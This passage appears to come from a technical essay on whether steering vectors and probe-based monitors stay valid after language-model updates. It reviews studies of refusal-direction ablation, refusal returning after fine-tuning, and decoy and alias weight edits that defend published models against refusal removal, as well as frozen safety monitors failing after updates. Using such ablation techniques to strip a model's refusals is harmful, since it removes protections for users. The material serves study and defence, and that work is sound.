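The two-number example shows how the panel can miss such a change. Suppose the output is a single logit, the old sensitivities are J = (1, 1), and the panel contains only r = (0.6, 0.8). The response per unit of push is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. An update changes the sensitivities to J′ = (0.2, 1.6), and the response is still 0.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.4. But a unit push along (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to r, lowered the logit by 0.2 before the update and raises it by 0.8 afterward.

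A behavioural score discards still more information, because it reduces all the logits over a whole answer to one number and then averages over prompts. The study of seven prompt types found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. For example, across 200 prompts, steering might make 60 answers more sycophantic and 20 less so in one version of the model. The average response would be the same if steering made 40 answers more sycophantic and none less so in the next version.

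A changed response is also harder to interpret because the later layers aren't linear, so J in the formula depends on the activation they receive. If an update alters only the early layers, the later layers receive a different activation and may respond differently to the same steering vector. A tester could then wrongly conclude that the later layers had changed, even though they are identical in both versions.

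A well-chosen panel of vectors is a better sample than counting dimensions suggests, though how much better is unknown. If a few directions have most of the influence on behaviour, then 12 vectors chosen because they change behaviour account for more than 0.3% of that influence. Training may also change the weights more along such directions. In a study of steering built into model weights, Glass and colleagues found that later fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random ones.

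### What the linear formula leaves out

The formula assumes weak steering and describes a single next token. Real tests use steering strong enough to change behaviour and score a whole answer, in which every steered token becomes input for the next. The response curves described earlier are also nonlinear, and their shapes differ. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a minority of traits, mainly format and style, benefited from stronger steering instead of peaking early.

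Shih and colleagues illustrate how strong steering can be. They steered Qwen2.5-7B to put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English into Spanish, starting from prompts whose worked examples had shuffled answers. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations on shuffled and correct examples. They compared the effect of steering with the effect of copying the activations from the correct prompt into all the remaining layers. Full-length vectors produced 54% of the copying effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Vectors scaled down to the length of the typical difference produced 0.7% and 1.7%.

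That drop does not itself show that the linear formula fails. Dividing 54% by 77 gives 0.7%, which is what Shih and colleagues measured, and dividing 82% by 26 gives 3.2%, which is within the error for Llama. A more direct test, if it holds up, shows that the formula describes steering at working strength poorly. The researchers removed from each vector the part that should, to first order, favour the right answer over a wrong one. Under the linear formula, the effect on that preference should have vanished, but it stayed at 54% in Qwen and 80% in Llama. A different vector with the same first-order effect as the original produced only 10% in Qwen and −14% in Llama. However, the numerical errors in matching the vectors' lengths were roughly ten times the limit the researchers had set in advance, so they draw no conclusion from this test.

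When the response curve is bent, two vectors that look equivalent to first order may behave quite differently in practice, so steering might distinguish more vectors than the proof implies. But the bend also helps the sceptic, because it makes it harder to infer how the model changed from a change in the response.

In the same experiments, no other direction of equal length had much of the desired effect in Llama. In Qwen, however, a vector built for a different task produced more of the effect (67%) than the verb-tense vector did (54%). A steady response to the verb-tense vector in Qwen would therefore hardly be evidence that anything specific to verb tenses had survived.

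### Where the effect arises

One experiment in the same paper tests how deep in the network a steering vector takes effect. An added vector stays in the residual stream, so Shih and colleagues could subtract it at a later layer while keeping whatever the layers in between had computed from it. If those layers had already turned the vector into a lasting internal state, the effect should have persisted after the subtraction.

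Early subtraction removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases, seven per model across four simple word tasks. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 or layers 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. The vectors whose settings the paper details were inserted earlier, at layers 7 and 8.

This suggests that the response in a version test may depend mostly on layers far from the one where the tester inserts the vector. An update could then rework much of the middle of the network without affecting the response, and a changed response would not show that the layers just after the insertion had changed.

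However, this evidence comes only from function vectors for tasks such as translation, and nobody has done the same with persona vectors. Subtracting the vector may also do more than undo its addition. If the middle layers had already cancelled half of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave half a vector in the opposite direction, which might wipe out a state that did exist. Shih and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of the vector quickly becoming self-sustaining. Still, a tester could run the subtraction on both versions of the model. A change in the depth at which the effect survives would be better evidence of where the model changed than the size of the response is.

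### Refusal that returns while the edit stays in place

Glass and colleagues show how far behaviour and internals can diverge under ordinary training. They removed the refusal direction, fully or in part, from the weights of five chat models. They then trained each model further in two separate ways, one using supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and the other using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences scores highly. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

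| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. The two used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that RLHF itself weakens such edits less. Glass and colleagues think the difference comes from how strongly the training pushed the model towards refusing. About 260 of the 262,144 fine-tuning examples (0.1%) were refusals. RLHF pushed the model less directly, since it was never shown a refusal to imitate.

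The obvious guess is that fine-tuning put the refusal direction back. To check, the researchers compared the edit E, the change they had made to the weights, with U, the change that later training made:

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A value of 1 means training undid the whole edit, and 0 means it undid none of it. Over 20 runs, some of which used a second kind of edit meant to shorten answers, the value averaged 0.09% and reached at most 0.79%. Refusal had largely come back, although the edit was still in the weights.

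Something else must now produce the refusals, and Glass and colleagues don't know what. They suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal in these models. This is plausible because the edited weights still write very little along that direction, so a second ablation would have little to remove. But they did not steer the models again after training, so the steering response is unknown. They also measured only the edited attention and MLP output weights, not the other attention weights or the token embeddings.

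If that suspicion is correct, ablating the old direction would remove about 90% of the original models' refusals on average and almost none of the fine-tuned models' refusals. A response test would then detect a change that inspecting the edited weights would miss. It would not show how the fine-tuned models now produce refusals, and the weight measurements did not show this either.

### An alarm without a diagnosis

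Defenders of the test can accept nearly all of this. Software developers run regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change. A failed check rarely shows what the fault is, but it gives developers a reason to look for it. A changed steering response can likewise be a reason to search for the attention heads that matter or to inspect individual answers. Even Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering can reliably modify behaviour, though they object to treating the vector as an explanation of that behaviour.

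This is a good reply when the response changes. It helps much less when the response is steady, because a steady response is reassuring only if the response usually changes when something is wrong, and nobody can assume that with 12 vectors and thousands of dimensions.

A tester could widen coverage by adding random vectors and comparing the logits directly instead of scoring behaviour. For a random direction u of length 1, the average squared length of (J′ − J)u is the sum of the squared entries of J′ − J, divided by the number of dimensions. A few random directions can therefore roughly estimate how much the sensitivities have changed overall, wherever the change is, provided it isn't concentrated in very few directions. But almost any update changes the sensitivities somewhat, so the test would flag nearly every release without showing which changes matter.

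The narrow panel has the opposite weakness, but this matters less to a developer who steers a deployed model with the same 12 vectors and only needs them to keep working.

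## Whether the vector went stale or the mechanism changed

A frozen vector can stop working after an update for two reasons. The mechanism may have changed, so that the behaviour no longer runs through the part of the model that the vector acts on. The test is meant to catch this change. Alternatively, the vector may have gone stale because the model works as before but carries the same information along another direction or at another layer. A developer can fix a stale vector by computing a new one.

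How much a stale vector loses depends on how far the direction has moved. Suppose the new version carries its refusal signal along the unit vector r′, and the frozen unit vector r has a cosine of c with it. Adding r pushes the activation along r′ by c units for every unit added. Ablation suffers more. It turns the signal r′ into

r′ − r(r·r′) = r′ − c·r

and the component of this along r′ is 1 − c², so ablation has removed only c² of the signal. At a cosine of 0.9, addition keeps 90% of its push and ablation removes 81% of the signal. At 0.7 the figures are 70% and 49%, and at 0.3 they are 30% and 9%.

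Drift alone can therefore weaken the response to ablation while the response to addition looks almost steady. But a model that has acquired a second copy of the information would show the same pattern.

### How far the refusal direction drifts

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction through instruction tuning. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten passes over a mix of logical reasoning and general dialogue data. At several checkpoints, they re-extracted the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The direction drifted throughout training in all three models, but the sharpest shift came early and was visible after one pass. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers and still strong near the output.

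The replay study measured cosines of 0.891 in Llama and 0.737 in Mistral after ordinary task training. At those values, ablating the frozen vector would remove 79% of the signal in Llama and 54% in Mistral if nothing else had changed. Much of the movement comes early, so even a short update can make a vector stale.

Du and colleagues suspected that drift was one reason why tuned models refuse less, so they tried to prevent it. They added a penalty to the training loss:

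L = task loss + α × (change in how far each training activation extends along the original direction)

With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction typically drifted less and the model stayed safer, without hurting task performance. Values of 1 or 2 made the model safer still but hurt task performance. The paper presents this as strong support for its hypothesis. But the penalty discourages both turning the direction and weakening the signal along it, and preventing either could explain the safer behaviour.

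*RefusalGuard* tries to measure the two changes separately. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just ten harmful examples. They tracked how much of the activation on harmful requests lay within the original refusal cone, and they also re-estimated the cone and compared it with the original:

drift = 1 − (average cosine between the best-matched axes of the two cones)

As attacks succeeded more often, the activations moved steadily out of the original cone, and the cone itself steadily turned. But a turned cone is enough to make the activations align less with the original cone, even if the signal is as strong as ever. To find out whether the signal has weakened, a tester also has to measure it along the new direction.

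### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

The broadest evidence on staleness comes from probes, which developers increasingly attach to deployed models as monitors. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes were trained to detect four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether the text contains personal information, and whether a request is unsafe or only sounds unsafe. With six layers and five probes per setting, this gave 2,520 combinations.

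Duan counted a big drop when a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and a failure when it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Big drop | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (five methods) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter run alongside the model | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| The same adapters merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

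The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide to be in doubt, but the percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests, because the cells are not independent. The five probes in each setting were trained on overlapping samples of the same data. Merging an adapter gives almost the same model as running it alongside the base model, and nearly the same cells failed both ways. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four training set-ups on each of two models.

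The four properties also differed a great deal. The drop rates here cover all the updates together.

| Property | Median AUROC before the update | Big drop |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe, or only sounds it | 0.993 | 7.9% |

Duan calls the last of these the refusal-compliance monitor. It was the most stable of the four, even though some of the adapters had been trained on refusal and safety. But its labels describe the request, so the probe detects whether a request is dangerous rather than whether the model will refuse it. Its stability therefore doesn't show that frozen refusal vectors stay valid.

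Each probe's initial accuracy may also partly explain the ranking, since the more accurate a probe was before the update, the less often it had a big drop. Suppose an update reduces the separation between the two groups by 20% for every property, and each probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. An AUROC of 0.993 then falls by 0.018, which does not count as a big drop, while an AUROC of 0.848 falls by 0.053, which does. The same amount of drift could therefore produce different drop rates, and the adapters trained on personal information probably widened the gap further.

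### Why the repairs point to movement

A probe can fail on a new version of a model because the model has lost the information or because it now encodes it differently. Duan retrained probes on the new version's activations in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance, so the information was still there in a form that a linear probe could read.

Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through both versions and fitted a linear map A that turns the new version's activations into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe h then read the mapped activations:

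score = h(A·x_new)

In a separate grid of 216 cells, 111 were stale enough to need repair, and the map repaired them all. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half of the loss counted as a repair, but the typical repair recovered much more. The AUROC for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes much worse, and so did random rotations.

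The map's success is good evidence of movement because the map cannot have learned the distinction itself. Duan fitted it without labels showing which texts contained personal information, and a linear map cannot restore information that its input lacks. Duan also used the same map for every property, fitting only one per model, update and layer. The update seems to have rearranged the activations in a way that a single linear map can largely undo.

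In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They train the probe on those angles, so they don't need a fitted map. If an update rotates the whole residual stream, the anchors rotate too and the angles stay the same. Their main version joins the activations from all layers before measuring the angles, so nobody has to choose a layer. They report that these probes stay more reliable than standard ones after updates. The method helps with monitoring but not with steering, because a tester can't add a list of angles to the residual stream.

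### Why a repaired probe does not settle the causal question

None of this shows what the model does with the information. Duan did no steering and describes the study as behavioural, not mechanistic. A model can represent a request as dangerous and answer it anyway, as the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined seem to do. If an update had cut the link between recognising danger and refusing, both kinds of repaired probe would still work, but it would be wrong to conclude that the refusal vector had merely gone stale.

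A steering vector may also have to change differently from a probe. Suppose an update doubles the first of two activation values and leaves the second alone. The difference in means goes from (3, 4) to (6, 4), and a steering vector has to change in the same way. A probe that computed 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second must halve its first weight to 0.3 to keep the same score. The steering vector therefore turns towards the first axis while the probe turns away from it. They would turn together under a pure rotation, but an update may not be one.

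Duan's map runs from the new version to the old, which is what a frozen probe needs. A steering vector has to travel the other way, so the tester fits a second map, B, from old activations to new ones:

v_new = B·v_old

The result is a realigned vector. Bakker and Louizos cite earlier work that fits maps to transfer interventions from one model to another, so the idea has precedents. However, Duan's results cover only probes.

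Ablation needs both maps. On the new version, the tester measures the component with the realigned probe and subtracts that much of the realigned vector:

x′ = x − (B·r)(r·A·x)

In the doubling example, the old activation (5, 5) becomes (10, 5), and r = (0.6, 0.8) becomes the realigned vector (1.2, 0.8). The realigned probe gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, the same as before. Subtracting 7 times (1.2, 0.8) leaves (1.6, −0.6), which is the old result, (0.8, −0.6), with its first number doubled.

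### Old and new directions at old and new layers

A direction can also remain useful while the best layer for it changes. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a version of Llama-2-7B-chat fine-tuned on medical data. They extracted one refusal direction from the original model and one from the medical model, each at the layer the selection procedure picked for that model. Then they tried both directions at both of those layers in the medical model.

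They did not add a vector during generation. Instead they edited the weights with which the layer writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·W

The edit changes a layer's output from y to y + αr(r·y), which amplifies the part of y that lies along r. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against the medical model.

| Direction | Layer | Attacks with optimised text | Attacks on the sampling process |
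|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original model's | Medical model's | 4% | 10.8% |
| Original model's | Original model's | 20% | 11.6% |
| Medical model's | Medical model's | 25% | 16.4% |
| Medical model's | Original model's | 27% | 18.6% |

The old vector at the new layer worked best. A tester who kept both the vector and the layer fixed would have seen optimised attacks fall by 11 points instead of a possible 27.

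Chhabra and colleagues then examined the new layer using 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The two groups were less separated in the medical model than in the original along the old direction, the new one and a third one fitted to other prompts. The layer's contribution along each refusal direction was also roughly a quarter smaller. Almost none of that loss came from the layer's own weights, so it must have come from the layer's input from earlier layers. The part of the model that turns the signal into refusal may therefore be intact but receiving a weaker signal, which is neither a stale vector nor a replaced mechanism.

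The experiment does not cleanly compare the old direction with the new one. The old direction came from the last token of the prompt and the new one from four tokens earlier, and Chhabra and colleagues attribute the old direction's advantage to how selectively it acts at that last token. As written, their formula uses each vector at its full length, so a longer vector would also steer more strongly. The medical model already refused all ordinary harmful requests, so those requests could not show any improvement. Chhabra and colleagues also tested the full set of combinations on only one model and did not ablate either direction.

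### Edits that mislead re-extraction

Re-extraction fixes a stale vector only if the recipe finds the direction that the model uses. Two recent papers describe edits to a model's weights that make the recipe miss this direction. The edits are meant to protect published models from people who remove refusals. The papers are useful here because the researchers know what they changed.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal mechanism in place and add a distraction. They rewrite as little as one MLP neuron in each of several layers. The neuron reads a, the strength of the refusal signal, and writes along a decoy direction u at right angles to the refusal direction. When a is large and positive, it writes about

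s·β·a²·u

where s and β are constants. When a is negative, it writes almost nothing. Harmful requests therefore gain a large decoy component and harmless ones a much smaller one, and the difference in means points mostly at the decoy.

Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by 5 along the refusal direction and by 25 along the decoy. The re-extracted vector then has a cosine of 5/√(5² + 25²), or about 0.2, with the refusal direction. Ablating this vector removes the decoy, but any refusal signal that later layers add loses only about 4% of its strength. This helps explain why the decoys generally have to be at or before the layers that produce refusal.

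In Llama-3-8B, ablating re-extracted directions made the original model comply with 85.1% of harmful requests and the edited one with 1.8%. The tester would not have discovered the problem by using a larger extraction set. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the set from 32 to 1,024 prompts per group, compliance stayed between 6% and 12%, because the decoy shifts the true averages and not just the estimates.

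A tester with only the re-extracted vector would conclude that refusal no longer depended on a single direction. Muhamed and colleagues did not ablate the original direction on the edited model, so we can only predict the result for a frozen vector. It should still remove most refusals, because the edit is designed to keep the original mechanism and the original direction activates the decoy neurons. But some refusals may now depend on the decoys, since the edit cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests from 41% to 6% even without ablation.

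The decoy works because its size does not rise in proportion to the refusal signal. When the same researchers instead used a linear edit to turn the refusal direction by 60 degrees, re-extraction found it. Ablating it then produced 68% compliance, not far below the 80% in the unedited model.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the signal instead of hiding it behind a larger one. In the simplest form of the method, a layer that would have written y writes

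y′ = y − r(r·y) + a(r·y)

where a is now a random vector, the alias. The first two terms are directional ablation, and the third puts the same signal back along the alias. Truong then adjusts the later weights that read from the residual stream so that they respond to the polluted activations as they did to the clean ones.

Re-extraction still partly works on these models. On a refusal score where higher means more refusal, ablation lowered the original Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7 and the edited one from 10.2 to 7.8. It lowered the original Gemma-2-9B from 7.1 to −16.0 and the edited one from 7.2 to −1.3. The edit shrank the response by 45% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. One would expect re-extraction to partly succeed after a linear edit, and it may fall short because different layers write to different aliases. In Gemma, the edit also reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 56%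 to 34%, so it did more there than move a signal.

Truong does not report ablating the original direction on the edited models either. The frozen vector should have little effect on them, because the edited layers no longer write along it. This is the opposite of the prediction for decoys, and it depends on Truong having replaced the right direction. The method takes r from the main axes of variation in centred activations. If Truong centred each group on its own average, this removed the difference in means, the same problem as in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues. The original direction could then be largely untouched, and the frozen vector would still work.

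### A procedure for telling the cases apart

The earlier table of variants compares frozen and re-extracted vectors. Adding a realigned vector helps distinguish a moved direction from a changed mechanism, because the tester can compute this vector without running the extraction recipe on the new version.

1. Apply the frozen vector at its original layer. If the response is weak, try neighbouring layers, and give the random control vectors the same choice of layers. The best of several results will tend to look stronger than one fixed in advance.
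2. Fit the maps between the two versions on texts that are not in the panel. Then check whether a frozen probe for the same property regains its accuracy on the mapped activations. If it doesn't, the map is poor or the information has gone, and a weak response to the realigned vector is hard to interpret.
3. Steer with the realigned vector, scaled to the same fraction of the average activation length.
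4. Re-extract the vector from the new version and steer with that.

The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern. "Steady" again means close to the response on the reference version.

| Frozen | Realigned | Re-extracted | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | No detectable change for this vector |
| Weak | Steady | Steady | The vector went stale, and the new version uses the moved direction as the old one did |
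| Weak | Steady | Weak | The direction moved and the recipe no longer finds it, as may happen with aliases |
| Steady | Steady | Weak | The recipe failed or a decoy misled it |
| Weak | Weak | Steady | The behaviour now runs through a direction that does not correspond to the old one |
| Weak | Weak | Weak | The behaviour no longer depends on one such direction, or all three vectors missed it |
| Steady | Weak | Either | The map is probably at fault, so refit it |

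The probe check matters most when the frozen and realigned vectors both have weak steering effects. If the realigned probe detects the property as well as it did before the update, the information is still present and the map has aligned the probe with it. The weak steering response then suggests that later layers no longer use that information, which is much stronger evidence of a changed mechanism than a weak response to the frozen vector alone.

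A tester needs to choose the texts for the map carefully. Texts unrelated to refusal may provide little information about where the refusal direction moved, while harmful requests activate any decoys, which the map could then absorb. A tester can fit one map with harmful requests and one without, then check whether the two realigned vectors agree. A full map between activations of 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million entries, so fitting it requires activations from a lot of text unless the tester restricts the map, for example to rotations.

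None of the studies discussed here ran all three vectors on the same pair of versions. The replay study's Llama result would be a good first case for that test.

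## Whether a changed response comes from noise, scale, competence or the model noticing

A response can also change when the vector is still good and the mechanism is intact. The tester may have used different questions or a noisier vector, the score may have reached the limit of its scale, or the new version may be better at the task. Some models can also detect steering, which could change their response.

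### Variation between prompts

Early studies of steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question they measured

m = (logit of the answer that shows the trait) − (logit of the other answer)

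at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of m against the strength should be positive if the vector works. In several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, so steering pushed the model the wrong way.

Some of this variation had nothing to do with the trait. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the trait answer was (A) as often as (B), and "Yes" as often as "No". Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one differed between datasets. An update that changed only how a model handles answer letters could therefore change its response to steering on a sycophancy test. Reporting the response separately for each letter and word would show whether this had happened.

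Pairing can't remove this variation if the tester replaces the prompts between releases, perhaps because the old ones have leaked into training data. If the effect of steering has a standard deviation of 50 points across prompts, the average effects on two separate sets of 200 prompts will typically differ by 50 × √(2/200), or 5 points, even if the model hasn't changed.

### How many examples make a stable vector

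Re-extracting a vector adds noise, because the vector is an average over a limited number of examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples and compared it with vectors built from random subsets of those pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity with the reference was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough.

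That is a little optimistic for a version test, because the subsets and the reference share examples. If individual pairs scatter randomly around a common direction, two vectors built from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + k/n)

where k is the scatter of the pairs relative to the squared length of the true vector. A cosine of 0.95 in Braun's set-up implies a k of about 24. Two separate sets of 150 pairs would then give vectors with a cosine of only 0.86, and two sets of 250 would give 0.91. A tester who used fresh examples for the new version could mistake that gap for a moved direction.

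Using the same examples on both versions cancels much of this noise. It works less well for persona vectors, because each version writes its own answers.

The number of examples used to extract a vector can also change the shape of its dose-response curve. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that, for a "vegan" persona in Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from more examples kept improving at higher ones. The panel should therefore include the size of the extraction set as well as the coefficient.

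Researchers disagree about whether a vector's quality is visible before anyone steers with it. Braun found that steering worked better when the two groups of examples were well separated along the vector, as measured by

d′ = |mean₁ − mean₂| / √[(variance₁ + variance₂)/2]

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports similar correlations across several model families. Bas and Novak, however, found no relationship across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). They appear to have used the gap between the groups without dividing it by the spread, and they scored written answers where Braun scored a choice between two options. Either difference could explain the conflict. Reporting d′ for both versions takes little work, and a sharp fall in d′ would be a reason to suspect the re-extracted vector before suspecting the model.

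*SteerCheck* (2026) uses a stricter control than a random vector. It builds comparison vectors the same way as the real one but randomises the signs. If such a vector shifts behaviour as much as the real one, the shift is not specific to the trait. With k = 24, though, a comparison vector typically has a cosine of about 0.2 or −0.2 with the real vector, so a tester needs several.

### The choice of test questions

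The questions on which a tester uses a vector can matter more than the data behind it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their reasoning. The researchers built vectors to make the models mention the cue and measured

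change = (answers converted − answers regressed) / (all answers)

A converted answer mentions the cue only with steering, and a regressed one only without it.

In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the rate of mentioning the professor by 0.26 on MMLU, 0.10 on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and 0.06 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Vectors built on a different dataset or with a different cue did about as well as the matching vector. Four ways of constructing the vector gave similar results on MMLU, between 0.24 and 0.28.

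A tester who switched from MMLU to GPQA between releases would therefore see the response fall by about three quarters even if the model had not changed. The unsteered model mentioned the cue in 62% of its MMLU answers and 47% of its answers across the GPQA cues, so the smaller response on GPQA is not explained by a lack of room for the rate to rise.

A weak response on one set of questions is also poor evidence that a vector has stopped working. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built on MMLU and BBH did not help on either dataset but did help on GPQA. The effects were small, and each test set had only 129 to 165 questions. Still, a panel with at least two sets of questions per trait would guard against this mistake.

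The system prompt can also affect how a model responds to a steering vector. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait and checked whether vectors extracted without them still worked. The ranking of datasets by steerability held up well in Llama (a correlation of 0.89) and less well in Qwen (0.69). Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. If a developer ships a new system prompt with new weights, the tester should run both versions of the model under the old prompt before attributing a change to the weights.

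### When a trait becomes the default

A steering response can shrink because the model now shows the trait without any help. Zeng and colleagues sorted their 53 traits using the unsteered score B, out of 100, and the gain Δ at the highest coefficient, both averaged over the layers they tried:

- **Natural:** B is at least 70 and Δ is at most 10.
- **Steerable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at least 10, with scores trending upwards in at least one layer.
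- **Intractable:** B is below 70 and Δ is at most 10, or the recipe yields no usable vector.

The table gives the number of traits in each category. It leaves out "evil" in gpt-oss-20b, for which the recipe produced no vector.

| Type of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General personality and style | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
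| Primary-school teaching | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Task-related | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |
| Total | 28 / 24 / 1 | 18 / 29 / 5 |

The categories are rough. Moving the baseline threshold by 5 points changed no labels, but moving the gain threshold by 5 points changed up to ten labels per model. A trait with a high baseline and a gain above 10, such as optimism in gpt-oss-20b (baseline 76.0, gain 10.3), fits none of the definitions.

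A trait that once appeared only under steering can start to appear without it, while the steering vector keeps working. Suppose, for example, that the score follows an S-curve and that adding the vector raises the log-odds of the trait, ln[p/(1 − p)], by 2 in both versions of the model.

| | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 30 | 76 |
| New version | 55 | 90 | 98.5 |

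Adding the vector now raises the score by 8.5 points instead of 46 because the score is near its ceiling, although the vector pushes the model exactly as hard as before. Subtracting the vector lowers the new version's score by 35 points, which shows that the vector still works. Scoring log-odds or logits, as Tan and colleagues did, also avoids the problem because neither has a ceiling. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative coefficients, so their results do not show whether the directions behind the natural traits still work.

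They also found that the unsteered score was enough to predict the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This is partly because the unsteered score is half of the label's definition. But it means that when a label changes after an update, the cause may be little more than a change in the unsteered score.

An update that makes a model more sensitive to a vector can also lower its trait score. Trait scores tend to peak and then fall as the coefficient grows, so the same coefficient can push the more sensitive version past the peak. Measuring again at half the coefficient would show this, because the new version's response would be larger than the old version's there.

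### What the model is able to do

Nadaf (2026) concludes in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that steering with function vectors redirects abilities a model already has and doesn't teach it new ones. Nadaf tested function vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals and naming a country's capital, in six models. Accuracy with steering correlated strongly with the model's accuracy without steering or worked examples (r = 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Steered accuracy was also higher in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, by 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral.

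These figures need care in a version test because they measure accuracy under steering, not how much steering changes accuracy. If steering did nothing, steered and unsteered accuracy would be identical, and so perfectly correlated. Some or all of the gain from instruction tuning could also come from better unsteered answers. Subtracting unsteered accuracy from steered accuracy removes that part of the gain.

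The model's competence at the task can still affect the response. When the task was to name a thing's category, such as "animal" for "dog", steered accuracy was 0.902 for the Gemma base model and 0.085 for the Llama base model. If an update taught the Llama model this skill, the response could jump even if the part of the model that processes the vector had not changed.

To check for this, the tester can measure how well each version does the task when the prompt contains worked examples, and calculate

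share = (steered − unsteered) / (with examples − unsteered)

Suppose the old version scores 0.10 unsteered, 0.30 steered and 0.40 with examples, and the new one scores 0.10, 0.50 and 0.70. The response to steering has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, but in both versions it is two thirds of the gain from examples. The new version is better at the task, and the vector brings out the same proportion of what it can do. This proportion becomes unstable when the gain from examples is small.

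However, a model's ability to perform a behaviour when instructed doesn't guarantee that steering will produce it equally well. When Bas and Novak instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer as public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 89.1 out of 100, but steering reached only 51.4. For personality traits, steering did slightly better than instructions, at 90.8 against 87.9. It is therefore normal for steering to reach only a low share of the instructed score for some behaviours, and only a change in that share between versions is informative.

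### Effects on behaviour that nobody meant to steer

A score can change because steering affected outputs unrelated to the behaviour it targeted. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions and so entangles unrelated behaviours.

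Here is an invented example of how this could make a version test give a wrong result. Each version completes 100 sentences, and its score is the number of non-stereotyped completions.

| | Stereotyped | Non-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either version, unsteered | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Old version, steered | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| New version, steered | 48 | 50 | 2 |

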